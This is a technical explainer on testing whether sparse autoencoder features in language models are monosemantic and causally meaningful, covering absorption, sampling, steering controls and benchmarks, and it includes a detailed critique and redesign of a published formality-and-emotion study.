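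One known cause of poor coverage is *feature absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024), which can occur when one concept contains another. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, so a mathematics unit should fire on it, but leaving that unit off reduces the SAE's sparsity penalty.

Suppose a text about algebra adds 1 along a mathematics direction and 1 along an algebra direction at right angles to it. Two separate units would each have a value of 1, and the penalty would be proportional to 2. A single unit whose direction lies halfway between the two can reproduce the same vector with a value of √2, so the penalty is proportional to about 1.4. Including the mathematics component in the SAE's algebra unit therefore lowers the penalty. The mathematics unit then fires on geometry and statistics but not on algebra.

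If an emotion unit has a gap like this for grief, a factorial test will miss it when none of the stimuli involve grief. If instead the formal emotional texts are mostly letters of condolence and the informal ones are mostly about joy, the unit will be inactive in the formal cell and active in the informal one. The tester will then conclude that formality affects the unit, when the real cause is the kind of emotion.

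Larger dictionaries have more specialised units, so absorption may explain part of the fall in coverage. Other causes may also contribute, because Tian and colleagues found the same decline in all seven kinds of SAE they tested, including one designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries.

### Units that pass a test but mix several concepts

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a real model's activations contain. In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from directions they had chosen.

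Li and colleagues tested whether units in video models respond to movement. A moving ball also changes position, so a unit that only registers "ball on the left" can look like a movement detector. To separate the two, they made clips of a white ball on a grey background, starting the ball at random points in an area larger than the screen. This made the ball equally likely to be at any visible point in every frame. A unit that responds only to position then has the same expected value in every frame, so its expected covariance with the ball's speed is zero. If the average covariance over many clips differs significantly from zero, the unit must respond to something besides position.

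The artificial activations had 768 dimensions. Five directions carried properties of the movement: speed, direction, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity and amount of acceleration. Another 100 carried properties that stayed constant within a clip, and 50 carried position. The activations also included some random noise. Li and colleagues trained an SAE with 6,144 units on these vectors and applied the test to each unit.

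All eight units that passed responded to movement. On average, 58% of a unit's squared length lay along the five movement directions, compared with 0.3% for the units that failed. But none matched any one planted direction. The closest had 58% of its squared length along vertical velocity, 9% along horizontal velocity and 4% along acceleration, with 29% outside the movement directions. It also passed the test for speed, although less than 0.1% of its squared length lay along the speed direction. Another unit passed the tests for all five properties.

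The test ruled out units that respond only to position, as proven. It doesn't show that a unit responds only to movement, or to only one kind of movement. Similarly, a significant emotion effect with a negligible formality effect rules out a unit that responds only to formality, but the unit may also respond to other content.

The amount of mixing in this experiment may not be typical. The SAE was trained on only 19,200 vectors, about three per unit, and captured only about half of the variance, so a better SAE might have separated the directions more cleanly. But the planted directions were at right angles, and the directions of real concepts may not be. When Li and colleagues gave every pair of movement directions a cosine of 0.5, 20 units passed, and on average only 24% of their squared length lay along the movement directions.

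Li and colleagues also tested SAEs trained on real video models. One had 6,144 units, of which 6,067 fired at least once on a set of natural clips, but only 637 gave usable results on the ball clips. These simple, well-controlled stimuli left about nine-tenths of the units untested, mostly because those units never fired on them.

Better stimuli can't remove the problem entirely. Li and colleagues prove that for clips with *T* time steps, where *T* is at least 3, every set of stimuli leaves some rival property whose covariance with velocity is at least (*T* − 2)/(*T* − 1) of velocity's own variance. With eight steps, the fraction is 6/7, because changes in velocity have seven independent components and the smallest accounts for at most a seventh of the variance. Removing that component from velocity leaves a rival property that shares at least the other six-sevenths. Removing each component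 in turn gives seven rivals. A tester could rule out any one of them with stimuli in which only the missing component varies, but no set of stimuli can rule out all seven.

These rivals are nearly copies of velocity, so confusing them with it might do little harm. More familiar rivals are easier to handle. Li and colleagues chose movements that made the five properties in their test almost uncorrelated with each other, but they could do this only for properties they had listed beforehand.

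### Checking a unit on natural text

A test for monosemanticity uses natural text on which the unit fires, and the result depends on which of those passages the tester rates. Suppose the unit fires on 10,000 of a million random passages. Looking only at the 20 strongest would give a flattering picture, because labels fit best there. A simple random sample isn't ideal either, because most firings are weak and few strong ones would be in it. The tester can instead divide the passages into bands by their highest activation and have people rate a random sample from each band. The raters shouldn't know which band a passage comes from, and some of the passages should be ones on which the unit is silent. The results might look like this:

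| Highest activation in the passage | Passages | Rated | Emotional | Estimated emotional passages in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 500 | 100 | 95 | 475 |
| 1 to 5 | 2,500 | 100 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Below 1 | 7,000 | 100 | 10 | 700 |
| Silent | 990,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 19,800 |

Adding up the last column gives about 22,500 emotional passages in the million. The unit's precision and coverage then depend on how strong an activation has to be to count as firing:

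| What counts as firing | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive value | 27% | 12% |
| Above 1 | 66% | 9% |
| Above 5 | 95% | 2% |

Precision and coverage can each mislead when reported alone. The precision above 5 alone would make this look like an excellent emotion unit, but at that level it misses 98% of the emotional passages. A unit that fires on every passage would have perfect coverage and a precision of about 2%.

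The coverage figures are also imprecise because they depend on only 20 emotional passages among the 1,000 silent ones. The 95% interval for that share is about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the 12% coverage figure could be between 8% and 18%. Rating more silent passages would narrow that range more than rating more strong ones.

The non-emotional passages are worth rechecking because any closing brackets would appear there. If a tenth of the unit's firings were on code, a random sample of 50 firings would include no code only 0.5% of the time. Sampling firings takes far less effort than trying random texts until one produces an unexpected response. Once the tester has seen the brackets, they can include them as a factor in a new design.

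The result still depends on where the passages come from. A sample of web pages can't show how a unit behaves on long chatbot conversations or on text in languages the sample hardly contains. No sample covers every input a model may receive, so the tester should name the collection used in the report.

### When the narrower claim is enough

Monosemanticity may be too strict a requirement, partly because it depends on what counts as one concept. Zhang and colleagues argue that the set of inputs on which a unit fires is itself a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. On this view, a unit has several meanings only relative to a human vocabulary. They cite Cammarata, who argues that neurons that seem to have several meanings often detect a single coherent pattern.

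How specific a unit is also depends on the size of the SAE. In Templeton and colleagues' SAE with 1 million units, one unit responded to San Francisco. The SAE with 4 million units had two more specific units in its place, and the largest had eleven, an effect called *feature splitting*. Whether the original unit has one meaning or many depends on whether we treat San Francisco as one concept or distinguish places within it, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

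Li and colleagues give an algebraic version of the problem. Suppose a model represents velocity *v* along a direction **d**ᵥ and acceleration *a* along a direction **d**ₐ. For any number α,

$$v\,\mathbf{d}_v + a\,\mathbf{d}_a = v\,(\mathbf{d}_v + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_a) + (a - \alpha v)\,\mathbf{d}_a$$

The two sides are the same vector for every input, but the right-hand side has a different velocity direction and an odd new property, "acceleration minus α times velocity". The real velocity direction depends on which other concepts are on the list, so we can't identify it from the activations alone.

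Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't reliably settle whether a feature is monosemantic either, since two that differ only in their random starting values can learn different features. Leask and colleagues (2025) also argue that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis.

Others think that natural units may exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds each activation vector from a few features out of a large fixed dictionary. They prove that if the inputs combine those features in enough different ways, any smaller dictionary that describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features for some vectors. They compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who passes a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and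 "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

The theory predicts that many features will survive when an SAE gets larger, and that broad features lost to splitting will eventually return. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 units, and some broad features disappeared at middle sizes but returned in the largest SAEs. This is good evidence that these models' features aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a surviving feature fires on only one concept.

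Even if natural concepts exist, a single unit can't always capture one completely. Suppose the activation vector for a recipe lies exactly halfway between those for two emotional letters. The input to a unit's ReLU is then also halfway between its values for the letters, so a unit that fires on both letters must also fire on the recipe. Requiring several units to fire together doesn't help, because each has the same problem. A unit can avoid firing on the recipe by firing on only one of the letters, but then it misses part of the concept. Zhang and colleagues prove that in SAEs with a plain ReLU, a single unit can separate a concept only if no mixture of the concept's vectors coincides with, or comes arbitrarily close to, a mixture of the vectors outside it.

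Many purposes do not require monosemanticity. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires something close to monosemanticity, but a practical goal may involve only a limited range of texts.

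Suppose a company wants to use an emotion unit to pass upset customers' emails to a person. If customers never send code, it doesn't matter that the unit also fires on closing brackets. Formality should have little effect on the unit, because a polite complaint should get the same treatment as an angry one. A factorial test can check this. The company also needs to measure the unit's precision and coverage on a random sample of its own emails, where upset customers may be one in ten or one in a thousand. If it starts selling software and customers paste error messages into their emails, it will need a new sample.

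## Testing what the feature does to the model's output

The company with the emotion unit may also want its chatbot to write calmer replies, and could try turning the unit down. None of the tests so far can show whether this would work, because the model's later layers may not use the unit.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates the problem using a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to predict whether statements are true. Disabling SAE units that mattered to both the probe and the model had larger effects on the model's True/False answers than disabling units aligned only with the probe. The latter mainly changed the probe's output.

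### Ablation, clamping and steering

Researchers call setting a unit to zero *ablation*. Many of them use *steering* both for clamping and for adding a multiple of a unit's decoder direction. Clamping and ablation change the activation vector to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *c* is the chosen value. If the unit's value is 2, clamping it at 6 adds 4**d**ᵢ, and ablating it subtracts 2**d**ᵢ.

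Some experiments instead replace **x** with the SAE's edited reconstruction. This also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the output can change even if the unit has no effect. The formula above avoids this problem, but the edited vector may still be unlike anything the model produces naturally, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

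Ablating a unit changes nothing on tokens where the unit is already inactive. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret because other units may represent the same concept. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note that ablating units removes a concept's influence completely only if the tester has found all the units that represent it. If clamping a unit changes the output, that doesn't show that the model normally uses the unit that way.

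### Strengths and controls

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *RAVEL* that most conceivable interventions give a model internal values that no input would produce. To avoid this, they use the *interchange intervention*, which copies a feature's value from one input to another. The crossed stimuli suit this method well. In the house-sale texts, the tester can record the unit's value on "crying", copy it to "working" in the neutral version, and see whether the model's continuation becomes more emotional.

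When the model writes freely, there is no matching text to copy values from, so the tester can take strengths from the unit's positive values on natural emotional text, such as the median and the 95th percentile. If the unit normally fires on one token in ten, clamping it on every token is unnatural even at the median. The tester can try several strengths but should choose the final one on separate prompts.

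Almost any disturbance changes a model's output a little, so the candidate feature's effect should be compared with that of a control. The simplest control is a random direction of the same length, but this may be a weak test if most directions have little effect on the output. Other SAE units provide a stricter test. They should fire about as often as the candidate, because ablating a frequent unit alters more predictions, and the intervention should change their values by about the same amount. With 99 such controls, a candidate whose effect exceeds all of theirs has a *p*-value of 1/100.

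*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies this approach to a physics model. It matches controls on firing rate and excludes units whose removal damages the reconstruction in general. A feature counts as causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the controls' effects and is specific to the target concept.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used activity-matched controls to test 600 SAE units that were strongly associated with a concept. Of these, 191 could not be tested because their concept occurred too rarely in the test data, and another four because they had no suitable control. Among the rest, a strong association helped to predict, though imperfectly, which units would affect the model's predictions about their concept in particular. Units that showed no such effect may have lacked one, or the test may have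 missed it.

### A table of interventions and outcomes

To test specificity, the tester measures every outcome after every intervention. Suppose a model writes replies to 100 neutral prompts, with and without each intervention, and raters score the replies on seven-point scales. These invented results show the average changes:

| Intervention | Emotion | Formality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the emotion unit | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
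| Clamp the formality unit | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Clamp a matched control unit (average) | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

If both units had specific effects, the diagonal entries (+1.2 and +1.0) would be large and the other entries for emotion and formality would be near zero. The emotion unit fits this pattern. It lowers formality and coherence no more than a control unit does, so general disturbance could explain both changes. The formality unit is less specific, because its effect on emotion is half its effect on formality.

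A small entry needs an equivalence test, as a small formality effect did in the stimulus experiments. If the change in formality averages −0.1 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt, its 90% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.07. That interval extends beyond a margin of 0.12, a tenth of the effect on emotion, so 100 prompts are too few to call the unit specific. If the true effect is zero, about 750 prompts are needed for a 90% chance of showing that it lies within the margin.

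The average can also hide differences between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect, depending on the input. A unit that adds 3 points of emotion to half the replies and removes 0.6 points from the other half has the same average effect as one that adds 1.2 points to every reply.

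Some side effects come from the way people write, since formal writing tends to be less emotional. To check for this, the tester can ask the model to write formally and measure the change in emotion. If the instruction lowers emotion by about 0.5 for each point of formality, as the unit does, the unit is no less specific than the instruction.

### Word lists, classifiers and blind raters

The results in such a table depend on how the tester measures the output. Counting emotional words is quick and easy to reproduce, but it misses a reply that conveys sadness by describing an empty chair without naming a feeling. It also scores "I'm not sad" as sad, and gives its highest score to a broken model that repeats "sad" fifty times.

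A trained classifier can recognise emotion from context, but it may have learned that informal texts are usually emotional. An intervention that changes only formality would then seem to change emotion too. The tester can check for this by running the classifier on the confirmation set, where its emotion score should be the same for formal and informal versions. Even a classifier that passes this check may give meaningless scores to the garbled text that strong interventions can produce.

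Human raters can notice when a text is garbled and record this in a separate coherence score. Like the raters of the stimuli, they should see the texts in random order and without labels. They have time to rate only a limited number of replies, so small effects may go undetected, and an angry tone may lead them to score formality lower too. A sensible compromise is to score all the replies with a classifier and have raters check a random sample from every condition.

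The model's next-token probabilities can reveal shifts too small to appear in a few written replies. They also measure the output directly, whereas a probe's accuracy on the model's activations can change even if the output stays the same.

### RAVEL's cause and isolation scores

The RAVEL benchmark (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, the tester copies a feature's value from a sentence about Tokyo into the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". If the feature represents only the continent, the model should complete the prompt with "Asia". With the same edit, it should still complete a prompt about the language spoken in Paris with "French".

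The *Cause* score is the share of edits that change the intended attribute to the new value. The *Iso* score, for isolation, is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct, and the *Disentangle* score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested several ways of finding features in Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
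| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE with 16,384 units | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Best supervised method | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would average about 50%, because its Cause score would be near zero and its Iso score near 100%. So the average alone doesn't show whether the SAE's units were useful. The best supervised method, which learns a group of directions from examples of successful edits, scored clearly above 50%.

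Some side effects appeared with every method. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Since the methods have different training objectives, the likely cause is how the model stores these facts.

Newer SAEs score higher on a different version of the test. Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for SAEs by training a mask to choose the units, and a supervised method reached 0.87 on their version. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this version five times on an SAE with about 65,000 units for Gemma 2 2B. The Disentangle score, which is the average of Cause and Iso, had a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.001. Cause had a mean of 0.676 and a standard deviation of 0.019, so Iso must have fallen by about as much as Cause rose between runs. A tester should therefore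 report both Cause and Iso, because the balance between them can change even when their average is stable.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SAEBench also includes *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), which compares the diagonal of an intervention table with the rest. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate probe to recognise each of five professions in short biographies and each of five categories of Amazon product. For each class, they ablated the SAE units that contributed most to its probe, in sets of 5 to 500, and measured the accuracy of all five probes for that dataset. If ablating the "dentist" units lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, the difference is 0.17. The TPP score is the average of this difference over the classes.

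The calculation is fast because it doesn't rerun the language model after the ablation. For the same reason, it can't show any effect on the model's output.

Recent results also cast doubt on TPP as a measure of SAE quality. Chanin found that the score fell as SAEs trained for longer, at every set size of 50 or more units, which would imply that training makes them worse. He also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. With sets of ten units, the score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 50 units on the Gemma SAE, two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, a gap nearly as large as the average score of 0.094. Chanin advises against using TPP. His audit concerns comparisons between whole SAEs, so it doesn't rule out an ablation test of a single unit that measures the model's output.

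### Comparing SAE units with supervised features

A poor result is easier to interpret if the tester can compare it with how well an edit could have worked. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) made this comparison for GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and the order of the names.

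For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gave one vector for "the single name is Mary" and another for "the single name is Alice". To replace Mary with Alice, they subtracted the first vector from the sentence's activations and added the second. They counted the edit as successful if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with activations from a sentence in which the name was Alice.

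They then tried to make the same edits by removing one SAE unit and adding another, and measured how much the removed unit had contributed to the reconstruction. Without this check, an SAE with a separate unit for every combination of names and order could do well, because swapping two of its units would give the right answer even though the SAE hadn't separated the attributes.

SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty did much worse than the supervised vectors, but TopK SAEs and another recent type came close. They came closest when an algorithm chose units by how near they brought the activations to the target, regardless of what those units normally responded to. An SAE with its decoder directions frozen at their starting values did much worse, so learning useful directions mattered. Makelov and colleagues trained the successful SAEs on sentences from the same templates, and note that the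 method is still hard to apply to less rigid tasks.

### Selective features with broad effects

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) tests whether features that look separate can be steered separately. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Each concept was spread over many SAE units, but most units were informative about only one concept, so they expected steering to be selective.

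For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they clamped the unit most correlated with it and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. A unit's *selectivity* is its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others. A concept's *independence*, calculated from its column of the table, is the effect of its own unit divided by the sum of the effects of the other units. In the invented table, leaving out coherence, the emotion unit has a selectivity of 1.2/0.1, or 12, but emotion has an independence of 1.2/0.5, or 2.4, because the formality unit also affects it.

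Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs and models, and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76. So the side effects together were larger than the intended effect, though each one could still be smaller. With eight other concept values, for example, a selectivity of 0.25 would mean that the average side effect was half the size of the intended one. A few units had higher selectivity, up to 1.29.

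Mueller and colleagues also clamped two units at once. The combined effect almost exactly matched the sum of the separate effects, with an *R*² of 0.98 or more on the log-odds scale (another scale might show an interaction). The lack of interaction doesn't make the units specific. If a sentiment unit raises the log-odds of past tense by 0.5 and a tense unit raises them by 2, clamping both raises them by 2.5 with no interaction, even though the sentiment unit affects tense.

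These results show that a unit can activate selectively without having selective effects, but they may overstate the side effects of ordinary activations. The selectivity scores come from clamping units at five times their highest value in the training data. The probes also measured the last layer's activations rather than the text the model would write.

### Expected effects with unexpected activations

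A unit can also change the emotion expressed in the output without appearing to respond to emotion. Suppose a unit fires on phrases like "I'm so" and makes "sorry" or "happy" more likely to come next. The texts that activate it most strongly would suggest a label such as "informal intensifiers", and a search for units that respond to emotional texts might miss it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured this difference in Gemma 2 models. It scored each unit using the words that the unit's decoder direction promotes most. The *input score* is high if the unit fires on those words, and the *output score* is high if steering the unit makes the model produce them. Units with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

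Two more recent papers report similar results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the units with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports five cases in which a feature passed one of two tests, detecting a concept or controlling it, with a specificity score between 143 and 310, but scored exactly zero on the other. It recommends validating each feature for its intended use and repeating the validation after retraining the SAE.

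The company may therefore need two units, one that fires on emails from upset customers and another that, when turned down, makes the chatbot's replies calmer. Calling both "the emotion feature" would hide this difference. Each label would be more useful if it listed separately what the unit fires on and what changes when someone intervenes on it.

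## A published test of formality and emotion, step by step

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin applied most of the steps described so far to formality and emotion: selecting features with contrasting texts, comparing four conditions with ANOVA, and clamping the feature with the highest *F*. Claflin first published the paper in 2025 and a revised version in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026. Claflin aimed to find features that represent how formality and emotion combine, rather than to show that a feature responds to emotion alone.

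### Primary and secondary features

Claflin proposes that a model stores both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". An ordinary SAE adds up its units' contributions, so it needs a separate unit to represent each such combination.

The experiments use the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. A TopK SAE with 50,000 units supplies the *primary features*. A second network, called a neural factorization machine, then takes the values of those units and predicts the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. One part of this network is linear. The other multiplies the units in pairs:

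$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\sum_i \mathbf{v}_i f_i\big)^2 - \sum_i (\mathbf{v}_i f_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} (\mathbf{v}_i f_i)(\mathbf{v}_j f_j)$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the value of unit *i*, **v**ᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers for that unit, and the multiplication is done position by position. Suppose a formality unit has a value of 2 and an emotion unit has a value of 3, and their lists begin with 0.5 and 0.4. The pair then adds 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2 to the first position. If either unit is at zero, the pair adds nothing. (The paper prints the formula without the outer brackets, presumably by mistake, since a single unit could then produce an output by itself.)

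A second SAE splits the resulting signal into 7,500 *secondary features*, which are meant to capture combinations. They belong to a small part of the system, since the multiplied pairs removed only about 1% of the first SAE's error. The whole factorization machine reduced that error by 23.4%, but the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the improvement.

### Selecting the features

For each property, Google's Gemini wrote one set of texts with it and one without it. Claflin compared the two sets with *t*-tests and kept the primary feature with the largest difference, which was 21607 for emotion and 21781 for formality. The paper gives no *t*-values for these features and doesn't report how 21607 responds to formality or 21781 to emotion. Each label is therefore based on a difference between two sets of texts, and the largest of 50,000 differences can be large by chance.

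For the secondary features, Claflin used texts in all four combinations of formality and emotion. Feature 4022 had the highest *F*-statistic (26.72, *p* = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹). Feature 2020 had the highest average activation on formal emotional texts (0.517) but weaker interaction effects than 4022.

The paper doesn't say how many texts there were, but the statistics reveal it. Another feature, 1113, had an *F* of 0.022 and a *p*-value of 0.996. That pair of values fits three numerator degrees of freedom, as a comparison of four conditions should have. With two, the *p*-value would be 0.98, and with four it would be 0.999. Given three, the *p*-value for feature 4022 depends only on the degrees of freedom within conditions:

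| Texts per condition | Degrees of freedom within conditions | *p*-value for *F* = 26.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 32 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 36 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 11 | 40 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Only 36 matches the reported value, so the ANOVA probably compared 40 texts, with ten per condition if the conditions were equal in size. This inference relies on rounded figures and assumes one score per text.

The effect size, eta squared, is 3 × 26.72/(3 × 26.72 + 36), or 0.69, so differences between the conditions account for about 69% of the variation in feature 4022's scores. That figure is probably too high, because 4022 was chosen as the best of 7,500 features on these same texts. Even if no feature responded to the conditions, the largest *F* would be about 9, giving an eta squared of 0.43.

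### What the *F* of 26.72 leaves open

The result survives a Bonferroni correction, since 7,500 × 2.85 × 10⁻⁹ is about 0.00002, but the margin depends on how often the feature fires. A feature that fired with the same value on eight of the ten texts in one condition and on nothing else would have an *F* of 36, higher than that of feature 4022. Yet eight texts drawn at random from the 40 would all fall in one condition about twice in a million draws, which becomes 0.02 after correction. With seven active texts, *F* is 21 and the corrected value is 0.19. The *F* for feature 4022 lies between these two. A max-statistic permutation test on the same 40 texts would show whether its *p*-value can be trusted.

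A more serious problem is that 26.72 is an omnibus *F*. When the four conditions are the same size, it is the average of the separate *F* values for formality, emotion and their interaction, so those three must add up to about 80. If feature 4022 responds only to formal emotional texts, each value is about 27. If it is an ordinary formality feature, the value for formality is about 80 and the other two are about zero. The paper reports neither the three values nor the four condition means, so the activation data don't show that 4022 responds to a combination of formality and emotion.

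Claflin reports no test of feature 4022 on new texts. The difference would probably persist on similar texts, but testing new scenarios would show whether it depends on the particular topics or wording Gemini used.

When Claflin searched for the natural text that most strongly activates secondary features, the results were often the word "that" and punctuation such as a closing bracket. Claflin suggests that features for combinations may not have meaningful peaks in natural text. A simpler possibility is that some of them respond to "that" and to brackets, which formal writing may well contain more often. In the first draft of the house-sale texts, both formal versions contain "that" and neither informal version does. Counting these tokens in each condition would be a quick check, but inserting them into informal texts would be a better one.

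### Clamping feature 4022

To see what 4022 does to the model's output, Claflin multiplied its activation by −4, 0 or 4 and measured changes in the *logits*, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. Gemini 2.5 had supplied word sets for the four combinations, and the paper lists three words from each:

| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
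| Formal | perhaps, therefore, consequently | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary |
| Casual | yeah, basically, whatever | totally, literally, absolutely |

Fixing the word sets beforehand was good practice. In an ANOVA on the changes, the words' formality and emotion interacted (*F* = 5.06, *p* = 0.027). The changes for casual emotional words went in the opposite direction to those for the other words.

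Again the paper doesn't state the degrees of freedom. If the twelve listed words were the units of analysis, there would be eight within-group degrees of freedom, and an *F* of 5.06 would give a *p*-value of about 0.055. The reported 0.027 requires roughly 75 to 110 degrees of freedom, so the analysis must have had about 80 to 115 observations. These could be 20 to 29 different words per group, or a few words measured in several texts. In the second case the *p*-value is too small, because a word like "totally" is likely to behave similarly from one text to the next.

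Claflin reports significant interactions at all three clamp values, which looks like a result replicated twice. The figures suggest a single result at three sizes. A multiplier of 1 leaves the feature alone, so −4, 0 and 4 are 5, 1 and 3 steps away from normal. If each step changed the interaction by 0.00014, the sizes would be as follows:

| Multiplier | Steps from normal | Expected size | Reported size | Reported *p*-value |
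|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 | 0.00070 | 0.0007 | 0.0273 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00014 | 0.0001 | 0.0257 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.00042 | 0.0004 | 0.0397 |

The expected sizes match the reported ones after rounding. When every word's change grows by the same factor, the interaction and its standard error also grow by that factor, so *F* stays the same. The three tests therefore repeat almost the same information, which is why their *p*-values are nearly alike. The small differences between the *p*-values may come from nonlinear steps later in the model. These results don't show that stronger clamping makes the effect more reliable.

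The effect is also very small. The paper gives no units for these sizes, but if they are logits, 0.0007 changes the odds of a word by 0.07%, which no reader would notice in the model's writing. Multiplying the activation by minus four also probably gives a value the model never produces by itself, since SAE activations are normally zero or positive.

### An interaction between words

The larger difficulty is that the interaction does not establish Claflin's interpretation that the formality and emotion features combine nonlinearly. The ANOVA's factors describe the words in the output, and a direction can affect one group of words without any features combining.

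Suppose clamping adds a fixed vector to the activations that lowers the logits of "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" by 0.001 and leaves the other nine words unchanged. The analysis would find an interaction of 0.001, even though nothing was multiplied. An ordinary SAE unit that affects intensifiers could produce this result, which would then reflect emphasis rather than emotion. This could have happened here, because all three casual emotional words are intensifiers and none of them names a feeling.

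To show that two features combine, a tester has to change the features themselves and compare the effect of turning on both with the sum of their separate effects.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds terms to the decoder for the products of two or three features, so it is clear which features each interaction involves. In one example, a feature for "star" and one for "coffee" combine in text about Starbucks. The strength of these learned interactions had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features were active together, so they don't simply reflect co-occurrence.

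They also tested steering on 27 such combinations in GPT-2 Small, with 12 prompts each. Steering with a pair of PolySAE features improved the target word's rank in 230 of the 324 cases, and on average it beat steering with an ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 combinations. But the steering vector was the sum of the two features' directions, without the product term. The gains therefore show that PolySAE learned useful directions for single features, but they do not show how the product terms affect the output.

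### The controls

Claflin compares 4022 with two other secondary features and with the linear part of the factorization machine.

Clamping feature 1113 produced no significant interaction (*p*-values above 0.18), but this alone doesn't show that 1113 and 4022 differ. A feature whose effects on words had nothing to do with formality or emotion would produce a non-significant interaction about 95% of the time, so one such control hardly changes the odds that 4022 reached *p* = 0.027 by chance. Feature 1113 is also an extreme choice, since only about 0.4% of features that respond to neither dimension would have an *F* as low as its 0.022.

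Feature 31's activation did not differ across the four conditions. The paper reports no clamping results for this feature, so the activation data confirm only that some secondary features don't respond to these texts.

Clamping the linear part also produced no interaction, which Claflin describes as expected. But linearity is no reason to expect this result, since a fixed vector can produce an interaction between groups of words. These linear weights may affect all four groups similarly, or the test may have missed a difference.

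Claflin writes that these comparisons are not exhaustive and indicate "some specificity", and calls the secondary features largely opaque to direct inspection. The 2025 text says that less active features showed no interaction effects, but the later conference version says only that not all features showed significant ones.

"Specificity" here means that 4022 has an effect that the controls lack, not that it responds to one dimension and not the other. In the terms used for an emotion feature, the study supports a difference, because 4022's activation varies strongly across these four sets of texts. It gives weaker evidence that clamping 4022 shifts some groups of words differently from others, by a tiny amount. The paper's reconstruction results don't depend on either finding.

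### A redesigned study

A new version of the study could keep the model, both SAEs and the two-by-two design, and test two claims separately. The first is that a primary feature responds to emotion, and at most a fifth as strongly to formality. The second is that a secondary feature responds to emotion differently in formal and informal texts.

**Texts.** A language model writes four versions of each of 200 scenarios, one per condition, and raters who can't see the labels check all 800 texts. The word "that" and brackets appear equally often in every condition. The emotional texts cover several emotions, because a feature may affect only some of them. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) measured the causal effects of SAE features on six emotions and found one group of features that affected all six about equally and another that mainly affected particular emotions.

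The tester uses 50 scenarios for discovery and 150 for confirmation. The equivalence test determines the larger number. With an emotion effect of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between versions of a scenario, about 150 scenarios give a 90% chance of showing that formality's effect is below 0.08, assuming its true effect is zero and doesn't vary between scenarios. The tester runs this test separately on emotional and neutral texts.

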